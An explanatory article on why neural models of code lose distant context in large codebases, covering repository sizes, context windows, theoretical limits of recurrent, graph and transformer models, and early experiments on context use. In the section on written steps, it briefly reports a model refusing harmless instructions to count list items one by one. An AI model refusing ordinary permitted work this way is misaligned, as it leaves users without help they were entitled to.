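# Why neural models lose distant context in large codebases, and what long-context language models change

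## Why understanding code takes distant information

Neural models of code are machine-learning systems that predict, write, explain or repair code after training on large collections of existing programs. Researchers have built them on several designs since about 2014. In all of these designs, a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but the meaning of a line of code often depends on text far away from it.

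Programmers divide software into files and keep a project's files in a repository, along with their history of changes. A project usually has one repository, though a large system may use many. Repositories can be large. *Long Code Arena* (Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for code models, drew one group of tasks from the 100 largest Python repositories in its collection. The repositories used in the final tasks had a median of 240 files and 56,000 lines.

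Most code is in functions, which are named pieces of a program that other code can run, or "call". An import is a statement, normally at the top of a file, that makes functions from another file or a separately published library available. The call graph is a diagram with an arrow from every function to each function it calls. Two functions can be directly connected in the call graph but a hundred thousand lines apart in the text. A programmer can follow the arrow from one to the other, but a model needs both functions in its input or a way to fetch the missing one.

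In their code-completion tests, Bogomolov and colleagues sort each line by where the functions it uses are defined: in the same file, elsewhere in the project, or in files added in the same change. Information that a task needs from another file in the same repository is called cross-file context.

### The billing example

An invented example shows how far apart the relevant facts can lie. A company keeps its billing code in one repository. A different team maintains a currency converter in another. The billing function contains this line:

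```
total = convert(price, "EUR")
```

The converter's definition begins:

```
def convert(amount, currency, rounding="half_even"):
```

Until last month the default there was `"half_up"`, which rounds an exact half-cent upwards. The new default rounds it to the nearest even cent, a convention common in banking. At a rate of 0.85 euros to the dollar, a price of $2.50 comes to €2.125. The customer used to pay €2.13 and now pays €2.12.

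Neither file looks wrong on its own. The billing line is an ordinary call, and both rounding rules are reasonable. The rules differ only on exact halves, so most invoices stay the same and a casual test would probably pass. To find the fault, someone has to notice that the billing call doesn't specify a rounding rule, and compare the converter's current default with its old one, which is recorded only in the second repository's history.

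In a behavioural breaking change, a library's results change while the way to call it stays the same. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 cases from real Python and JavaScript projects. In one, a chat-bot plugin for coffee-shop polls moved to a newer version of lodash, a JavaScript utility library. In the old version, calling `_.sample()` with the number 3 returned three random items, but the new version ignores the number and returns one. The call still ran, but six tests failed, and the error messages named only the test file. Reading every change in a library is rarely practical, since the median difference between the old and new versions across the 100 cases was 115,866 lines.

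A change in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is a closer match to the billing fault. Version 0.22 changed the default for the gamma setting from "auto" to "scale". *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) describes how programs that relied on the default began to behave differently, although nothing in their own code indicated the change.

### Two meanings of "cross-project"

Researchers use "cross-project" for two largely unrelated things. Cross-project generalisation is how well a model does on projects that were not in its training data. A cross-repository task needs information from, or changes to, more than one repository.

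A good score on unfamiliar projects is no evidence about how well a model handles tasks that span repositories. Suppose a model trained only on public code completes lines in the company's billing repository about as well as in projects from its training data. It generalises well, but it will still miss the rounding fault if its input never includes the converter. A model trained on the company's own two repositories might catch the fault but do badly on another company's code.

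Cross-repository tasks also differ in how many repositories need changes. A programmer must understand two repositories to find the billing fault, but can repair it in one by writing the rounding rule into the call. Other faults need changes in both. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug between oauth2-proxy, which handles logins, and Higress, which routes web traffic. When a session was renewed, the software merged several cookies into one header and the login failed. The login worked only when oauth2-proxy kept the cookies as a list and Higress also processed each one separately.

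Some programming tasks require changes in several repositories. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,729,171 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 103 families of related repositories and found that 109,233, or about 6%, linked to another repository in the same family. Linked changes don't always belong to the same task. Of 2,188 groups of linked changes selected for manual review, only 635 proved to be a single feature or fix with substantial work in several repositories.

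### Tokens, windows and the size of codebases

Language models process text in tokens, often parts of words, which a program called a tokenizer produces. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) explains that tokenizers are usually built by starting from short strings and repeatedly merging pairs that often occur together in a body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens and unusual strings break into many. In an example from *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software packages, "Hello World" takes two tokens and the machine-generated name `_0x50e6` takes six. Any length in tokens is approximate because models use different tokenizers. For code and ordinary prose, Roberts and colleagues found gaps of roughly 20 to 50% between the most and least compact tokenizers.

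The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2025) traces its growth from a few dozen tokens in early language models to 128,000, a million and, in one case, ten million. Language models with windows of about 100,000 tokens or more count as long-context models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Code has to share the window with the model's instructions and the conversation so far.

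A model's context window is the most input it can accept at once. Its effective context, the length up to which it still uses its input well, is often shorter, and much of the dispute about long-context models is about this gap.

A million tokens hold 50,000 to 100,000 lines of code if each line takes 10 to 20 tokens, a range that covers the following estimates. Google's developer guide *Long context* equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines, or 20 tokens a line. It assumes lines of 80 characters, which fits the rule of thumb in Google's *Understand and count tokens* that a token is about four characters. Real lines tend to be shorter. The Python repositories in *Long Code Arena* average about 44 characters a line, or nearly 15 tokens at the three characters per token that Bogomolov and colleagues assume for CodeLlama, an older open model for code. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports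 1M tokens of context* (2025) puts more than 75,000 lines into a million tokens, or about 13 tokens a line.

Commercial codebases can be far larger than that. Anthropic mentions a 50-million-line Ruby codebase in its June 2026 report of a migration at the payments company Stripe. Stripe's *Formatting an entire 25 million line codebase overnight* reports that the company had 25 million lines of Ruby in 2024 and 42 million at the time of writing. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) cites repositories at Google with over a billion lines.

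| Body of code | Lines | Tokens, at 10 to 20 a line | Windows of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median large Python repository (Bogomolov and colleagues) | 56,000 | 0.56 to 1.1 million | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Mean large Python repository, same set | 170,000 | 1.7 to 3.4 million | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| Ruby code at Stripe, own count | 42 million | 420 to 840 million | 420 to 840 |
| Ruby codebase in the report by Anthropic | 50 million | 500 million to 1 billion | 500 to 1,000 |
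| Repository of a billion lines | 1 billion | 10 to 20 billion | 10,000 to 20,000 |

A fairly large open-source project can now fit into one window, or nearly so, but the biggest company codebases are hundreds or thousands of times too large. Even a ten-million-token window would hold only 1 to 2% of a 50-million-line codebase. At that size, the model can only be given selected parts of the code. Selecting those parts by search is called retrieval.

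### Five designs and how far each one reaches

The n-gram model is the simplest. It estimates the next token from the n − 1 tokens just before it and ignores everything earlier. In the notation of *Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness* (2024), where *t* with an index *i* is the token at position *i* and *h* is all the text before it:

P(tᵢ | h) = P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

In practice, n-gram models often use an n between 2 and 5, according to *A deep language model for software code* (Dam, Tran and Pham, 2016). After processing `convert(price,`, such a model has no access to the import at the top of the same file.

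A recurrent network processes tokens one at a time. At each step it computes a fixed-size list of numbers, called the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the current token. Information about the first token can in principle last to the end, but in practice it tends to fade. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell with learned gates that control how much old information stays, how much new information enters and how much the network uses at each step. Dam and colleagues give the example of a program that opens a file for writing, does unrelated work for many lines and then has to close the file. The memory cell can store the fact that the file is still open.

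A graph network passes information along links between parts of a program. In *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017) made each token a node and linked it to the next token and to the place where the program last changed the same variable, among other links. In every round, each node sends a message to its neighbours and updates its numbers using the messages it receives. They ran eight rounds, so information could travel at most eight links, but one link can span hundreds of lines.

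The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, uses attention to process each new token. It assigns a weight to every earlier token in the window and draws most on those with the highest weights. Attention alone ignores order, so a position encoding indicates where each token is relative to the others. Text outside the window has no influence, and the first transformers for code had windows of only a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. The term "earlier neural models" refers to these short-window transformers, together with recurrent and graph networks, mostly from 2014 to 2022.

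A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It searches a repository, opens files, edits them and runs tests, and the result of each step is added to its context window before the next. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. When a long session nears the window's limit, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. Researchers usually score agents by resolve rate, the share of tasks in which the agent's change passes all the required tests. For the billing fault, an agent could follow the import to the converter and look up its history without loading all of either repository, provided it has access to both and something prompts it to look.

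### The claim in three parts

A common account of this history makes three claims:

1. Earlier neural models failed to use distant context.
2. That failure limited multi-turn work, in which each request builds on the ones before, and tasks of many steps.
3. Long-context language models change this.

The criticism that code models miss distant context predates most of the models it is now applied to. In 2016, Dam and colleagues made it against n-gram models and proposed the LSTM as the remedy. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) also credited recurrent networks with reaching beyond the n-gram's short context. Whether earlier neural models "failed" therefore depends on the standard. They could use more distant context than n-gram models could, but far less than a whole repository.

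*Guided Code Generation with LLMs* (2025) makes the typical claim that the limited context window is one of the main obstacles to generating software that spans thousands of lines in many files. The paper's introduction states this as a premise and gives no measurement to support it. This causal claim is harder to establish than the fact that the window is short, because a long task can fail through poor planning even when every relevant line is in the window.

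*RepoReasoner* (2026) gives the optimistic view that larger context windows have helped models process long, intricate codebases more accurately and coherently. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) treat the idea that models can reason directly over entire codebases as an assumption to test. They found that successful agent runs typically stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, at most about 3% of a million-token window. If that pattern is general, much of the recent progress on large codebases comes from agents that search well and break work into short steps, rather than from the long window itself.

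## What theory says about losing distant information

A neural network can lose distant information for two reasons. The training signal may be too weak for it to learn the connection between distant parts of the input, or the network may lack the capacity to carry the information, however well it is trained. More or better data can make up for a weak signal but not for a lack of capacity. Recurrent networks, graph networks and transformers all have both problems, in different forms.

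### Recurrent networks

With x for the hidden state and u for the current token, step t of a recurrent network is:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ)

Training adjusts the network's weights using the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Suppose the network makes a mistake because of a token it processed t steps earlier. The gradient that connects the two passes through every state in between, and the chain rule of calculus makes it a product with one factor per step:

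∂xₜ/∂x₀ = (∂xₜ/∂xₜ₋₁) · (∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ₋₂) · … · (∂x₁/∂x₀)

In a real network each factor is a matrix, but single numbers show the effect. Over 200 tokens, which is only 10 to 20 lines of code, a factor of 0.9 per token gives a product of about 7 in 10 billion. A factor of 1.1 gives about 190 million, and training becomes unstable. These are the vanishing and exploding gradient problems.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning long-term dependencies with gradient descent is difficult*, showed why training gets harder as the gap between a piece of information and its use grows. The follow-up paper *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* traces the difficulty to the product of matrices that carries the gradient back across that gap. To hold a fact reliably, a network has to damp small disturbances to its state, which means the factors in this product are below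 one. The gradient therefore vanishes in the networks that remember most robustly.

Exploding gradients are easier to deal with. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed capping the size of each update, along with a softer constraint against vanishing. The LSTM addresses vanishing directly. As *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains, its memory cell connects to itself with a fixed weight of one, so repeated multiplication does not shrink the signal. In versions with a forget gate, the gate's value, which the network learns, replaces that fixed weight. At 0.999, about 82% of the signal survives 200 steps, but less than 0.005% survives 10,000 steps, or 500 to 1,000 lines of code. The network can avoid this decay, but only if it learns to keep its forget gates almost fully open.

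Gates don't enlarge the memory, which stays the same size however long the input is. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that this limits how long a string such a model can copy, whereas a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in the transformer's size. The limit comes from the number of bits the state can hold. A state of 1,000 16-bit numbers holds 16,000 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry nearly 16 bits, so the state can hold about 1,000 arbitrary tokens exactly, or 50 to 100 lines of code.

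Code is repetitive and few tasks need a perfect copy, so in practice the state can cover more code than that. The more serious problem is that the network has to discard details before there is any sign of which ones will matter. If the converter's file comes before the billing file, the state must retain the default `rounding="half_even"` along with thousands of other details in case a later line depends on it.

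### Graph networks

After k rounds of message passing, each node in a graph network has received information only from nodes up to k links away. More rounds extend this reach, but each node must then fit information from many more nodes into the same fixed-length list of numbers. If every node has four neighbours, eight rounds can bring in messages from as many as 4⁸, or about 65,000, nodes.

Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, named this problem over-squashing. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that recurrent networks have a milder form of it, because the amount of information they must compress grows linearly with distance, rather than exponentially as in graph networks. Alon and Yahav found that popular graph networks couldn't fit long-range examples in their own training data, which rules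 out poor generalisation as the explanation. Networks that absorb all incoming links equally suffered more than those with gates or attention.

Over-squashing also depends on the shape of the graph. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues proved in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature* (2021) that links with negative curvature cause it. These are roughly the bridges between clusters that have few other connections. A call from the billing code to a converter in another repository would probably be such a bridge. If the graph covers only the billing repository, it has no path to the converter, so extra rounds don't help.

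Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Alon and Yahav improved several heavily tuned models by breaking the bottleneck. *Position* (2026), which questions the relevance of over-squashing, reports experiments in which reducing it did not consistently improve accuracy. The two findings are compatible if many of the usual test tasks don't need distant nodes. A fixed-size vector can hold only so much information, but this limit matters only when the answer depends on a lot of distant information.

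### The cost of comparing every pair

In a transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model compares its query q with the key k of every token up to that point, converts the resulting scores z into weights α that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values v:

zⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d    αⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(z)    output = Σ αⱼvⱼ

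Here d is the length of the query, and the middle step is the softmax function. A transformer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, and stacks dozens of layers.

The path from one token to another is now a single step, so the signal no longer passes through thousands of multiplications. But long inputs need much more computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A million tokens is 1,953 times as long as 512 tokens and needs about 3.8 million times as many comparisons. For each head in each layer, the count goes from about 131,000 to 500 billion.

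That explains why the first transformers for code had such short windows. The limit comes from budgets and hardware and doesn't restrict what a transformer could learn. Engineers have since reduced the computation needed, partly by having each token attend to only some of the others.

### Dilution

Because the weights add up to one, tokens compete for them. Suppose one relevant token scores m above n other tokens that all have the same score. Its weight is then:

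α = eᵐ / (eᵐ + n)

| Margin m | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.0015 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.022 |
| 15 | 0.9997 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

A margin that is adequate in a short file is nearly useless in a full window, but the margin needed grows slowly. Keeping half the attention weight on the relevant token takes a margin of ln n for n competing tokens, which is 6.9 for a thousand and 13.8 for a million.

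Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, proved a more general version. If at least M other tokens score within Δ of the relevant one, its weight is at most 1/(1 + Me^(−Δ)). This limit falls as the number of near matches grows, not as the input itself gets longer. Near matches to the converter's definition would be other functions named `convert`, or other lines that mention rounding. A few thousand tokens of similar code could therefore do much more harm than a million tokens of unrelated text.

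*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that dilution is unavoidable if scores stay between two fixed bounds, because every weight must then shrink in proportion to 1/n as the input length n grows. The paper also shows that the weights of a model trained on sets of up to 16 items spread out towards uniform on larger sets. The proof doesn't establish how long an input must be before dilution becomes a problem. If a model's scores can span a range of 30, one token could in principle receive as much weight as ten trillion others combined.

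Designers can also make the scores grow with length. If the model multiplies every score by ln n, the margin becomes m ln n and the weight becomes nᵐ/(nᵐ + n), which approaches one as n grows if m is above one. In an experiment in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a model without scaling was poor at finding planted facts in texts longer than its training texts. Multiplying the scores by a constant 1.5 helped, and multiplying them by a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position helped most.

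The right amount of scaling is harder to determine. Earlier analyses recommended anything from the square root of log n to the square of log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026) showed in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that it depends on how many competing tokens score close to the top one. With too little scaling, the leading tokens stay mixed together, and with too much, the model attends almost only to the highest-scoring token. One setting is therefore unlikely to suit both a repository full of near-duplicates and one without them.

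Bansal and colleagues also tested dilution on code. They planted a one-line bug in an open-source repository and varied the amount of code around it from 5 to 10,000 lines. Accuracy fell sharply as the code grew for Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Something other than dilution could have caused the drop, so their second experiment is more informative. They stored the keys and values for a long input, then briefly trained only the weights that produce queries, which changes the margins but not the stored evidence. The 4-billion-parameter model's average scores rose by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-text benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the models had stored the information but failed to single it out.

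### Rotary encoding and rare distances

To mark where tokens stand, the Llama and Qwen families of open models use rotary position encoding. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. In complex-number notation, with the query at position a and the key at position b, *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) gives the score for one pair as:

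score = Re[q k* e^(i(a−b)θ)] = |q| |k| cos(φ + (a − b)θ)

Re means the real part, k* is the complex conjugate of k, θ is the rotation per token, and φ is the angle between query and key before rotation. The two positions appear only as the difference a − b, so the effect of position is the same for an import 300 tokens above a call anywhere in the file.

Each pair has its own rotation speed, so different pairs respond to different distances, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates. A pair that turns 0.1 radians per token completes a circle every 63 tokens and can distinguish nearby tokens. One that turns 0.0001 radians per token needs about 63,000 tokens to complete a circle. During training on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the slow pair never turns by more than 12 degrees. At a distance of 30,000 tokens, it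 has turned nearly half a circle, to an angle that did not occur in training.

Distances within the training length can also be a problem, because the longer ones are rare in training. In a sequence of L tokens, a distance of i occurs L − i times. When L is 2,048, a distance of 1 occurs 2,047 times and a distance of 2,047 occurs once. Distances of 1,536 or more make up only about 6% of all token pairs, even if every document fills the window. Real documents are often shorter, so the share can be lower still. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that it was below 5% in SlimPajama, a widely used training collection.

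*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) formalizes the consequence. If a distance occurs with probability p and the gradient from any one example is bounded, that distance contributes at most p times the bound to each update. The training signal for a rare distance is therefore weak because the data contain few examples of it, rather than because of the network's design, as in a recurrent network.

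An and colleagues tested this by training two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on sequences of about 2,000 tokens and one on sequences of about 4,000. They hid four six-digit numbers in a text and counted a length as effective if the model could find at least two. The 4,000-token model reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the 2,000-token model needed around a trillion. But both models reached an effective length of 1,280 after that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training data. How often a distance occurred in training predicted performance better than the length of the training sequences did.

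Two small models are too little evidence for a general law, but a further test supports the explanation. An and colleagues altered trained models so that they treated rare long distances as common shorter ones. Without retraining, scores on the same kind of search rose by an average of 18 points across seven open models. These models could evidently process distant text, but their position signals were interfering. More training on long documents should also help, so this weakness is a tendency rather than a fixed limit.

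### What one pass can compute

Even with perfect attention weights and position signals, a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each new token, which it produces in one pass through all its layers.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied function composition, in which the answer to one lookup is the question for the next. A prompt might list people's mothers and then people's professions, and ask for the profession of John's mother. In code, the lists would give the function that each call refers to and the default rounding rule of each function. They proved that a single layer fails on some inputs when

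H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d the length of each head's output, p the number of bits per number, and n the number of items in each list.

The proof involves three people. Grace knows which function each call refers to, Faye knows each function's default, and Xavier knows only which call to ask about. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can send him the function's name, but Faye doesn't know which default he needs, so she must send them all. There are nⁿ possible lists of defaults, so describing one takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about at least one of them. In a transformer layer, the text that Faye knows can affect each head's output only through d + 1 numbers, which gives the left side of the inequality.

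For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 66,048 bits, and the limit takes effect at about 5,300 functions. At 10,000 functions chosen at random, the layer must be wrong at least 17% of the time. Many repositories have that many functions. However, Peng and colleagues state that the argument does not hold for more than one layer. A second layer can use the result of the first lookup to make the second lookup.

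*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the limit to a longer composition and any fixed number of layers L, but only if Hdp is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L). For two layers of the size above, n would need to have more than a thousand digits, so the theorem has no practical consequences for code. It matters to theorists because it doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture.

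*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer can follow a chain of k links in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, so 11 layers are enough for a chain of 1,000 links. Once every token has stored where its own link leads, it can read the link stored at its target and jump two links ahead. Repeating this step doubles the distance each time, to four links, then eight.

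Questions about a whole network of links are harder. Graph connectivity, or reachability, is the task of deciding whether any path leads from one node to another. Peng and colleagues showed that no transformer of fixed depth can solve this for inputs of every size, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computer memory. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) constructed a transformer that solves it for n nodes using 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. Their construction can handle 128 nodes with 32 layers and 2.1 billion with 80.

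The construction behind the second figure also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, so a million-token window would have room for a graph of only 99 nodes, even though the figure itself seems large enough for any call graph. Some of the construction's heads can also attend to later tokens, which heads in ordinary language models cannot do. The result proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), transformers learn the task, but only from the right data.

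Merrill and Sabharwal trained models on a related task, in which the model has to track a state that every token changes, like a variable that a program keeps reassigning. Depth helped as the theory predicted, but their fitted line puts a 24-layer model's limit at only about 310 tokens. This is far short of its context window, so the model can attend to more tokens than it can compute with.

### The bandwidth limit

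Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, took a different approach with the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Cut a prompt in two at any point. The model can pass information from the first part to the second in two ways:

- a summary of a bits, which it must write without knowing what the second part contains
- b individual tokens from the first part, which it can choose after seeing the second

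A problem is BAPO-easy if fixed values of a and b are enough for inputs of any length and any cut, and BAPO-hard otherwise. Looking up one item in a list is BAPO-easy because a = 0 and b = 1 are enough. Reachability is BAPO-hard, since Schnabel and colleagues proved that for a graph with M links, either the summary must grow at least roughly as M^(1/3) log M or the number of tokens must grow at least roughly as M^(1/3).

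This theorem is about an abstract model that is generously assumed to have unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of positions. The requirement it proves is also modest, since the cube root of a million is only 100. Its relevance to real language models depends on the hypothesis that they have a small, fixed "effective bandwidth", far below what their size would allow. Schnabel and colleagues support this hypothesis with experiments but don't know why it would be true.

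They tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 without step-by-step reasoning. Most did well on the easy problems at every length, but none beat guessing on hard problems with inputs of 200 items. One test used code, giving the models two chains of variable assignments and asking which of two values the last variable held. Accuracy on this test was much lower than on a simple search through hotel reviews. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 also fell quickly to chance on reachability and two other hard problems, at sizes up to about 100.

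*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) also arrives at low bandwidth, through a separate line of theory. It analyses an idealised transformer that works on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Under certain conditions, only about log N bits need to pass from the first half of a 2N-token input to the second. That is too few to check whether the halves are identical, yet the same check is BAPO-easy, because the BAPO can use exact positions to look for a mismatch. Comparing two versions of a file could therefore count as possible or impossible depending on the idealisation, which is a good reason not to read any of these theorems as a direct forecast.

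To trace the billing fault, the model has to go from the call to the import, from there to the converter's definition, and from the definition to its earlier version. Three layers are enough for these three lookups. Schnabel and colleagues also showed that an abstract model with enough layers can follow a fixed number of hops with constant bandwidth. So if both repositories and the relevant history are in the window, no known limit prevents a model from finding the old default in one pass. If it fails, dilution by similar code is the more likely cause.

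Working out which of the company's invoices the new default could affect is harder, because it requires tracing every route through the call graph that ends at `convert`. This is a reachability problem, and its size grows with the codebase.

### Written steps and tools

These bounds all apply to one pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps gets a new pass for every token, and each pass can use the tokens already written. Schnabel and colleagues proved that such a model can, in principle, solve any problem a computer can solve by breaking it into steps that each need a summary of only two bits and three attended tokens.

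The number of steps needed depends on the problem. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that one written token per link is enough to follow a single chain, however long the input, so the billing fault would take only a handful. For reachability, the number must grow at least in proportion to the number of links in the graph. In their tests, GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on was almost always right, and the length of its reasoning grew roughly in line with the size of the problem. Since the computation for attention grows with the square of length, a question about 100,000 calls would take a great deal of computation to answer this way.

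A model also has to choose the right steps. With its internal reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 often refused instructions to count the items in a list one by one, or immediately gave a wrong total.

Writing out intermediate steps does not cure dilution either. Bansal and colleagues proved that a newly written token can carry no more of the relevant signal than its own attention weight on the source. If no step singles out the converter's definition, later steps have too little of its signal to use. In their bug-finding test, extra reasoning helped with short stretches of code but made almost no difference with long ones.

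Tools can avoid both problems by changing what the model has to process. A text search for `convert(` might cut a million tokens to a thousand, which at a margin of 5 raises the relevant token's weight from 0.00015 to 0.13. For the question about invoices, an ordinary program can search the call graph exactly, and the model only has to run it and read the answer. Tomlinson and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover tools or retrieval. An agent can still fail by searching in the wrong place.

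## Experiments on how much context earlier models used

Theory can explain why a network might lose distant text, but it doesn't predict how far back a particular trained network will use its input. Researchers first measured this by deleting or scrambling distant text and checking how much worse the predictions became. By 2023 they were also adding text from other files and checking how much the predictions improved. The models in these experiments are now long out of date.

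### Removing and shuffling distant words

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs on English text from Wall Street Journal articles and Wikipedia pages. They altered the text only at test time and measured the change in perplexity. The LSTM's perplexity on the news articles was 59, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 59 equally likely words.

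Researchers began by cutting off all but the most recent words. With the last 150 tokens of a news article, or the last 250 of a Wikipedia page, perplexity was only about 1% worse than with the whole text. The average of the two, about 200 tokens, is equivalent to 10 to 20 lines of code. How much context the models needed also depended on the word they were predicting. They needed only the last 10 tokens for words like "the" and the last 50 for frequent words, but more than 200 for infrequent words. Most names in a codebase are infrequent words, so models may need more than 200 tokens to predict them.

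The next experiment shuffled all the words beyond a certain distance. The order of words more than 50 tokens back made no difference to the predictions. Replacing those words with random ones did make the predictions worse, so the LSTM was still using them as a rough guide to the topic. For code this would be a serious loss, because 50 tokens is at most five lines. In `def convert(amount, currency, rounding="half_even")`, the order of the tokens determines which function and which parameter the default belongs to. A network with only an unordered record of these tokens might predict that rounding will come up again, but not which rule applies to which call.

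A third test covered words whose only earlier appearances were more than 50 tokens back. Deleting those appearances raised perplexity on the repeated words by 2%, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%. The LSTM was therefore predicting these words mostly from the topic and hardly copying them.

A cache can copy earlier words for an LSTM. It stores the network's hidden state at each earlier word and raises the probability of words whose stored state resembles the current one. On words that could be copied only from distant context, perplexity was 28% higher for news and 53% higher for Wikipedia without the cache. The distant words were therefore useful, but the LSTM needed a separate memory to retrieve them.

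These figures describe LSTMs with the usual training, not the limit of what an LSTM could do. Part of each increase may come from unfamiliar input, since the networks weren't trained on shuffled or shortened text. Cutting the context to 13 tokens raised perplexity by 25% here, but Khandelwal and colleagues point to another LSTM, trained with short contexts from the start, that did only about 8% worse. The training sets were also tiny, at 0.9 and 2.1 million tokens. However, changing the network's size or how far back the training signal went did not change the pattern of context use.

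### A cache for each file, folder and project

Programmers constantly invent names, but they tend to reuse each one close to where they introduced it. In 2014, Tu, Su and Devanbu exploited this by adding a cache to an n-gram model. The cache was a second n-gram model that counted only sequences in the current file and reset when the programmer opened another.

Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, nested several such caches inside one another. Their model works as follows:

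1. It counts the token sequences in each scope: a large collection of other projects, the current project, every folder on the way down to the current file, and the file itself. It subtracts each inner scope's counts from the scope around it, so that nothing counts twice.
2. It takes the tokens just before the cursor and looks up, in each scope, how often each possible next token followed them.
3. It starts with the estimate from the widest scope that contains the sequence and averages it with the estimate from the next scope inwards, continuing down to the file. The innermost scope therefore gets half the weight.
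4. It does this for every context length, from no tokens at all up to the longest, and averages each new result with the one before. The longest match therefore counts most.
5. When the programmer edits or changes files, it adds and subtracts counts, which usually takes a few milliseconds.

In one example, a programmer working on `Bill.java` types `customer.` and the model has to suggest the next token. The outside projects don't contain `customer.` at all. In neighbouring folders, it is followed by `ship` 60% of the time and `bill` 39%. In the current file, it is followed by `bill` 99% of the time. Averaging the folder and file figures gives 69% for `bill` and about 30% for `ship`, before the model mixes in the results for shorter contexts.

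The version they tested used at most the five tokens before the cursor, so all its information about the project came from the counts.

The training set was 107 Java projects with 16 million tokens, and the test set was 38 other projects. The scores below are in bits per token, and lower is better. A score one bit lower means the model gives the correct token about twice the probability on average.

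| Model | No updates during the test | Updates after each test file | Rest of the project available |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram, no cache | 3.94 | 2.64 | 2.32 |
| n-gram, file cache | 2.45 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| n-gram, nested cache | – | 1.70 | 1.41 |
| LSTM, 300 units | 3.22 | 1.84 | – |
| LSTM, 650 units | 3.03 | 1.91 | – |

Without updates, the simple file cache beat the larger LSTM by 0.58 bits. Both had access to the earlier part of the file, so the gap suggests that the LSTM used that text poorly, much as the LSTMs for English did.

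The LSTMs did better with updates, where each one trained briefly on every test file after making its predictions for it. The smaller LSTM improved from 3.22 to 1.84 bits, slightly ahead of the file cache and only 0.14 bits behind the nested cache. Evidently an LSTM could use information about a project once training had put it into the weights.

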